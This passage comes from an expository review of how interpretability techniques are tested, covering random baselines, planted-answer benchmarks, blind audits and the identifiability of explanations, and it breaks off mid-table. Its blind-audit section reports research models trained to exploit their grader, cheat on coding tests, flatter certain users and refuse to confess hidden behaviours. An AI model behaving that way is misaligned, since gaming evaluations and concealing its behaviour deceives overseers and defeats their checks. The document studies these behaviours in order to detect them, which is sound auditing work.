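Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few candidate features, face the same problem with words instead of pictures. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of candidates, so researchers use language models to label and grade them. One model reads the passages that activate a candidate most and writes a description. A model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages are the ones that activate the candidate. If it does this reliably, the candidate counts as interpretable.

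Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared the ordinary trained models with several others:

- models with all their weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- models with random weights except in the embeddings, the list of numbers that stands for each token (a word or part of a word)
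- models as they were before any training
- trained models that received fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time it appeared

Heap and colleagues graded 100 candidates from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the scores for the model that received fresh noise were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. They also cite earlier research in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

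The fresh-noise control suggests that random networks do so well because each token still has its own fixed embedding, and the random layers carry a trace of it forward. An autoencoder can therefore find a candidate that responds to one token. In a model with entirely random weights, one candidate responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It detected a five-letter string, but its automatic description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

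Heap and colleagues looked for the missing difference by measuring how widely each candidate's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had candidates that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

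Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models. They also suggest that an autoencoder could be describing a random network faithfully, since passing on which token is present is a simple computation. Their result weakens the average score as evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether any particular candidate feature is real.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

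A different control keeps the trained language model and restricts what the autoencoder can learn. An autoencoder's encoder determines which candidates are active and how strongly. Its decoder gives each candidate a direction, a fixed pattern of activations, and adds up the directions of the active candidates to reconstruct the original activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three restricted versions. The first had a fixed random decoder. The second had a random encoder in which training could adjust only the threshold at which each candidate became active. In the third, the decoder could learn, but every direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

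They compared these with ordinary autoencoders on several measures. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how accurately the best single candidate predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. For editing, they changed the candidates' values to try to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

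| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline does as well on every measure. Across all their settings, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

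The baselines are also less random than they sound. In the version that stays near its start, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 times the original with 0.6 times a learned direction perpendicular to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so most of the performance did not depend on the extra room for learning.

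The same caution applies to the automatic descriptions, for which this baseline scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90. A description covers the passages that activate a candidate. The encoder determines those passages, and in this baseline it was free to learn. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of candidates scored above 0.7. The descriptions therefore seem to depend on learning in the encoder, which is the part of the autoencoder they describe.

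Korznikov and colleagues defend testing candidates singly, even if candidates represent concepts in groups, because researchers label and edit single candidates, which makes sense only if single candidates mean something. They also repeated the probing with the best five candidates together, and the best baselines came within 3.0% to 7.9% of full training. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which seems right. A probing score of 0.72 looks much less impressive next to 0.69 than next to 0.5, and the difference from a good baseline is what needs explaining.

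### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning such comparisons into a formal test. Researchers choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, compute it for the trained network, and then apply the same technique to B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

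If none of 100 randomised networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20, p would still be below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the trained network is no different from the random ones, p will fall below that threshold at most 5% of the time.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a property from a network's activations. When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the network represents the property. Probes on BERT, a 2018 language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network probably preserves enough information about which words are present for a probe to pick out the negative words.

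For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers also contain the information, but the test doesn't show that it comes from training. A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. The randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, which gave an R² of about 0.45 on their own. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so its layers had learned something about geography that was not in the embeddings.

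The choice of random network determines what a low p-value means. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers add, whereas randomising everything tests for any effect of training. *Dead Salmons* asks researchers to state which comparison they made, but exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. It responds to researchers who expect better techniques to solve the problem by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. It adds that researchers who care only whether an explanation is useful still need the control, because a benchmark of usefulness can also produce a false positive without it.

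The paper calls this test "a low bar", and even a significant result can be misinterpreted. If a probe does better on the trained network than on random ones, that shows training made the property easier to read, but not that the network uses it.

The test can also miss faithfulness entirely. For feature attributions, *Dead Salmons* suggests setting T to the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing each input. In the model with two weights, the correct scores have a correlation of 1 with these effects for the trained weights and for every random set of weights. All 100 random networks tie with the trained one, and p is 101/101 = 1. The swapped scores have a correlation of −1 every time, so their p-value is also 1, even though T distinguishes them from the correct scores. A perfectly faithful technique is faithful to random networks too, so comparing the trained network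 with them can't show that the technique is faithful.

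## Tests against a known answer

Researchers use a positive control to test whether a technique's explanations are correct. They build a case whose correct explanation they already know, apply the technique and check whether it returns that explanation.

### Knowing the data and knowing the model

Researchers may know the answer because they know how they generated the data, or because they know how the model works. These are easy to confuse, but a model can fit the data perfectly without using the process that generated it.

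Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that looks for cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. We can reduce this to two features, where x₁ is 1 if the image shows a tumour and x₂ is 1 if it has a timestamp. Suppose researchers generate the labels from the tumour alone, so y = x₁, but every training image with a tumour has a timestamp and no other image does. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then make identical predictions on all of these images. Training happens to produce f = x₂, and two techniques explain it:

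| Technique | Score for tumour | Score for timestamp | Judged by how the labels arose | Judged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| B | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |

Anyone who graded the techniques by how the labels were produced would fail B for correctly reporting that the model had learned something else. An image with a timestamp but no tumour shows that this grade is wrong, because the model classifies the image as cancer.

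Researchers have made this mistake in practice. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues published a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Because a network could classify the images from the background alone, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a correct heatmap should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well when shown only the background or only the animal, so a heatmap that marked the animal might have been right. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to the benchmark in Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, because a network can classify the background without using an object in front of it, even if that object also predicts the label. The planted-frequency simulation of 2021 avoided this problem because only one frequency was informative.

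### A feature the model has to use

Zhou and colleagues' solution is to make the rest of the image less informative. They start with photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. Then they change the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A network that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

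max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.7, a network that ignored the watermark could reach 70% accuracy by recognising the birds perfectly. With r = 0.5, the birds are unrelated to the new labels, so it could only guess. Its chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network that does this must be using the watermark.

This establishes that the network relies on the watermark, but it could do so in more than one way. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network might classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept scores anywhere a planted change could have appeared, including places where none did.

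They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, using watermarks, blurring and three other changes, and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct heatmap of these networks should put nearly all of its score inside the planted region. None of the five techniques they tested did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides credit among features by a rule from game theory. It put 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have put 40% there.

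Faint noise can lower this measure sharply. If 5 pixels in a hundred belong to the watermark and score 10 each, while the others score 1 each, the watermark stands out clearly but gets only 50/145, or 34%, of the total. Noise explains another result less convincingly. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the planted change, yet for most techniques and changes the share of the score inside the region rose only slightly or erratically.

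Zhou and colleagues also planted a signal in beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which they could do only by using these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over eleven training runs. The attention weights may still have accurately shown which positions the network used, because each position in this network also carries information about neighbouring words. But a reader who took the weights as scores for the words would have missed the network's reliance on "a" and "the".

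Systems that select some words and predict from those alone did much better and usually chose almost exactly the right ones. They did worse when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and one design then often selected the uninformative articles in the other half as well.

Known answers can also help researchers evaluate other tests of faithfulness. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight attribution techniques by how well they agreed with masks designed to mark the correct features, then by three common tests that insert or remove features. Integrated gradients came first in two of these tests but seventh against the masks. The rank correlation with the masks was 0.02 for the insertion test, and 0.47 and 0.65 for the other two. Correlations across only eight techniques are imprecise, but these give little reason to trust the insertion test.

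### Networks built from a program

Zhou and colleagues' method reveals which features a network uses, but not how it computes with them. To test a claim about a circuit, researchers need to know the actual mechanism, and one way to ensure that is to build it themselves. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

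The programs are in a language called RASP, whose steps correspond to operations that a transformer can perform. Consider the task from Miller and colleagues' experiment, which is to compute what proportion of the characters so far are the letter "x". A program can do this in two steps:

1. Mark each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point.

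For the text "axbx", the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that the compiler turns operations on a single position into lookup tables and operations that combine positions into attention matrices. Here, the attention matrix would make each position attend equally to itself and all earlier positions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the program's variables get separate directions in the activations so that they don't interfere with one another.

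This gives researchers a network whose circuit they know completely, but which looks very little like a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero. That may make it unusually easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained another network to recover programs from compiled weights. It reproduced over 30% of them exactly, and over 70% of its programs behaved like the original. They attribute this to the simple form of the weights, so we shouldn't expect a similar success rate on ordinary networks.

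InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that are meant to be more natural. Gupta and colleagues train each one from scratch to follow a known circuit, which in 85 cases comes from a compiled program. They match each component of the circuit to a component of the new network and leave some of the network's components unassigned. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

- The network gives the wrong output on an ordinary input.
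- Someone exchanges the activation of an assigned component for its value on another input, and the output differs from the program's output after the same exchange.
- Someone exchanges the activation of an unassigned component, and the output changes.

Earlier versions of the method lacked the third penalty. To see why it matters, take a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components:

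a = 3x
b = x
c = −x
output = a + b + c + 2

Only a is supposed to be in the circuit. The output is always right because b and c cancel. It is also right when we exchange a. If x is 1 and we take the value of a from an input of 5, the output is 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, as the program predicts. But exchanging b in the same way changes the output from 5 to 9, so b affects the output even though it is supposed to be outside the circuit. The third penalty discourages such effects.

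Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. They measured how reliably each method ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it. ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps. Plain EAP, which uses a single gradient, did poorly. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had identified by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, but the InterpBench comparison did (p ≈ 0.0004). Geng and colleagues used InterpBench networks to show that circuit scores can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

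The ranking of methods may not hold for ordinary networks, though. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their trained networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every exchange succeeded. Small gradients would put plain EAP and Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage they might not have elsewhere. ACDC, by contrast, searches for circuits using the same kind of intervention as the training did.

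Even the known answer depends on the kind of intervention used to test it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros instead (zero ablation), some components outside it did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

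### Rules hidden in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in a language model with 2 billion weights. Each of the 720 resulting models answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. A random decision tree that uses one to four of those facts determines the correct answer. As with the watermarks, the researchers know which facts should matter, and they keep only models that are right more than 95% of the time. They don't claim that the models compute their answers with a tree.

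They were concerned that an auditor might discover the rule by asking the model and then credit the discovery to an interpretation technique. So they trained some models to explain their answers truthfully, others to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and others to give no explanation. A language model then acted as the auditor. It saw ten of the model's answers and, in most conditions, one technique's output for those ten cases. It guessed the rule, and a second language model used the guess to predict the model's answers to 90 other cases. The table shows how many of these predictions were correct.

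| Information besides the ten answers | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

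Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, gradients gave a small but consistent advantage, and the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave none. RelP's advantage looks larger when we score only whether the auditor identified the right facts. For models without explanations, RelP raised that score, which counts both missed and wrongly included facts, from 61.6% to 78.4%. The auditor often knew which facts mattered but couldn't work out the exact cut-off values from ten examples.

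Zhong and colleagues also examined the techniques' scores without the auditor. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for over half of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact it was scoring, whether or not the model used that fact. This evidence about faithfulness is more direct because it doesn't depend on how well an auditor used the output.

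### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the system that graded its answers. Three of four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques available in that audit, so we can't tell from the teams' success how much the autoencoders contributed. The teams also could not repeat the audit with different tools once they knew the answer.

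In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each audit afresh. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. Each then received one of two kinds of training not to confess, giving 56 models. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

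With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best additional tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. With one of these tools, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering a question.

The tools that used the model's internals helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful for particular behaviours. In one model trained to oppose AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, compared with 15 for the plain-text tool.

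A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a tool's explanations are false. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was closely related to the cheating. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Success is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because the agent often used a tool's output only as a hint about what to ask, and then found the behaviour through conversation.

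### From planted to natural behaviour

Researchers want to use these techniques on models in which nobody has planted anything, but tests on planted behaviours may not show how well the techniques will work there. The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that the models showed a given behaviour about equally often.

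They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using an oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The average was 10.8% when they altered the data in one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally, and 16.3% for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one behaviour they checked, so random variation is unlikely to explain these differences.

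In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found signs that planted behaviours can sometimes be harder to find than natural ones. They took 80 of the Pando models and planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The released models had kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and the new ones recovered most of the loss. The logit lens tended to become more helpful to the auditor in the models whose general abilities improved most. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage from planting can hide a behaviour from some techniques.

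Training can also plant something unintended. Wang and colleagues report that one released Pando model, trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no", gave no reason when asked for one. This came from the format of the training data and had nothing to do with the rule. In *AuditBench*, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A tool that made the model write the user's messages revealed this bias, because in those messages users said they worked at Anthropic, much like the users in its training conversations. A model that acquired the same bias in another way might not write such messages.

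In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested techniques on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model said that a short function, randomNum(max, min), returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were evidently an important cause.

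Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked a language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some conditions, access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions for either of the two models they studied.

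They suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word active in the model but absent from the conversation. By contrast, the cause of Gemma's mistake was already visible, and the predictor needed the information that the names led to the error. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the tool that describes activations stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

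This is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not transfer, though it covers a limited range of cases. Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude activation patching and other interventions, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. They also kept only behaviours with a clear cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal. The tools might still help with causes that are not visible in the conversation.

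Defenders of planted cases argue that failures are informative even if successes are not. Gupta and colleagues say that a technique that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results for a large one, and Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their simple rules. This argument is reasonable if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the technique. The small gradients in InterpBench and the damaged models in Pando are reasons to doubt that. A technique might fail on these models because of how researchers built them, and do better on an ordinary network.

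Anyone with access to the model could run the edit, which would make the test unnecessary. Karvonen and colleagues defend their test on different grounds, arguing that researchers most need interpretation techniques for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Researchers can't measure a technique's accuracy on those questions, so they have to measure it on similar ones with known answers.

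Planted cases are useful for the same reason, and researchers can make them more informative by varying them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behaviour in several ways and matching how often the resulting models show it. If a technique finds the behaviour in all of them, its success is less likely to depend on traces left by one training method. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a new model, researchers train a similar model that has to use a known feature and check that the technique finds it. For the X-ray network, researchers could add timestamps to images with randomly assigned labels. If a heatmap technique missed those timestamps, they would have little reason to believe a clean heatmap of the real network.

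## When different explanations pass the same test

For most networks, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers rely on tests that a true explanation should pass. But several different explanations may pass the same test. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Statisticians use the term for quantities that data can determine uniquely, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied it to explanations of neural networks.

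### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs a and b is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

| a, b | OR | AND | Only a | Only b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
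| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms give the same answers on all four inputs, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them. Their intermediate steps differ, but a network's activations aren't labeled with what they represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count every activation above 0.2 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 0.6.

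Exchanging activations gives better evidence. Suppose researchers run the model on the input (1, 1) but replace the second intermediate step with its value on (0, 0). In the first algorithm, AND changes from 1 to 0, so the answer becomes 1. In the second, "only b" is 0 on both inputs, so the answer stays 0. If researchers know which activations hold the second step, this exchange will rule out one of the algorithms.

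If they have to search for those activations, both algorithms may pass. Consider a network with two hidden layers:

p = a and not b
q = b and not a
r = a and b

s = p or q or r
t = r and not (p or q)

output = s and not t

On ordinary inputs s is OR and t is AND, so every exchange of s and t agrees with the first algorithm. Every exchange of p and q agrees with the second, because the output is 1 if p or q is 1 and 0 otherwise, regardless of r. Both algorithms therefore have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and both are correct. The network first finds the one-sided cases and then computes OR and AND from them, so a researcher who stopped after finding one algorithm would have missed half of the mechanism.

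### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to list every circuit in it, so they could count how many explanations met the usual standards.

They first tested each possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. 85 circuits did. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

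They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They had listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two by hand. Both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and together the two formulas fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The larger number is less worrying because the readings were not tested by exchanging activations, and a neuron like the one with activations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 has two readings from the start. The 85 circuits passed only a test of sufficiency, which a main unit and its dormant backup can each pass, and two of the circuits might differ by a single connection. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence of a problem because each correctly predicted the result of every exchange.

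The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell somewhat as gates were added, up to about four, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons.

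They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits that performed the task. They acknowledge that large language models might be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

The XOR network had only so many neurons to which the researchers could assign an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, which looks for variables in combinations of neurons, allows far more possibilities. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may first translate a layer's activations into new coordinates in any reversible way, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any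 network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.
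- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The third assumption can fail in theory, because some language models may have words in their vocabulary that they can never output. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The proof works by choosing coordinates that each identify the whole input. In a simplified version for XOR, without the spare coordinate that the full proof needs, we can translate the activations for inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) into the coordinate pairs [1, 1], [2, 2], [3, 3] and [4, 4], respectively. Either coordinate then reveals both inputs, and therefore the value of any intermediate step we choose.

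We can now repeat the exchange that separated the two algorithms. Replacing the second coordinate of 4, 4 with its value on (0, 0) gives 4, 1. This pair never occurs naturally, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. We can choose activations that make the network answer 1, which matches the first algorithm, or 0, which matches the second. If we settle the other 11 unnatural pairs in the same way, the translation does the algorithm's computation and the network only outputs the answer.

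A proof that such translations exist doesn't mean that researchers will find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used small reversible neural networks as translations and compared these with rotations, which are linear. Their first task, taken from the original work on distributed alignment search, has a network compare two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network does its work. With the more flexible translations, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network.

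The next experiments used Pythia language models and a version of the task with John and Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million weights, with nearly perfect accuracy. The untrained models couldn't do the task, so the translation must have supplied what was missing. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so these experiments show that the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

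One of the algorithms for comparing pairs copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of translation, although the theorem implies that a perfect translation should exist. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were not powerful enough.

### Which translations to allow

The obvious reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. These can't assign the unnatural pairs one at a time, so the construction in the proof no longer works. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear translation rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task, as one would hope. But researchers would have to assume that networks store information linearly, and some may not. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small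 recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they knew of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

Linear translations can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but is not connected to anything later. Suppose the choice between "is" and "are" depends on another number, which is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The new neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", so the activations for the two subjects are (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). If we patch "the woman" into "the man" along the direction that combines both numbers equally, each number rises by 2 and the result is (1, 0). The first number now has the value for a plural subject, so the model writes "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, even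 though the model never uses the gender neuron.

This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the model normally uses the pathway that changes the verb, and the patch merely connects it to unrelated information. The 2026 paper reports that distributed alignment search found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

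Another reply is to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the translation. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect throughout training, while one- and two-layer translations became perfect only later. This suggests that training made the algorithm easier to find. But nobody knows how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, and researchers never settled the same argument about probes. Using an untrained network as a control avoids this problem, because any accuracy the same translation reaches on that network can't be due to the network's training.

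The most promising reply is to require the alignment to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training. The result therefore depends on what researchers count as a new case.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their answer. They compare the theorem to an older dispute about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions make this trivially easy, and David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that even causal relations are not enough if any translation is allowed.

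A circuit that compares two pairs of items illustrates the difficulty. It first checks whether the items in the first pair match, then works out the final answer directly from all four items, without checking the second pair separately. But we can recover the result of that missing check by testing whether the first check and the final answer agree, so with a suitable translation the circuit implements an algorithm that checks both pairs.

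Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal kind of implementation, because we can use the translation to control the circuit, but they deny that it always gives a good explanation. If a child who can match shapes and faces checks each pair separately, we would expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. An explanation that is correct only for the cases used to find it would not support that prediction. They cite research by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear translations to locate variables in language models and could then better predict how the models would behave on variants of a task.

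This seems the right requirement for explanations that people will apply to new inputs. More than one explanation may meet it, because two algorithms may generalise equally well. It also doesn't determine which part of the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention does not establish this by itself.

### One explanation for models that behave differently

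The reverse can also happen, when the same explanation fits models that behave in quite different ways. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a large group of feature attributions that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These techniques compare the model's output for an input with its output for a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average over the training data. They satisfy two conditions:

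- Complete: the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- Linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

With a single feature x and a baseline of 0, completeness alone requires the score to be f(x) − f(0). The table shows four models at x = 1.

| Model f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Output as x rises slightly above 1 |
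|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| The larger of x and 1 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises |

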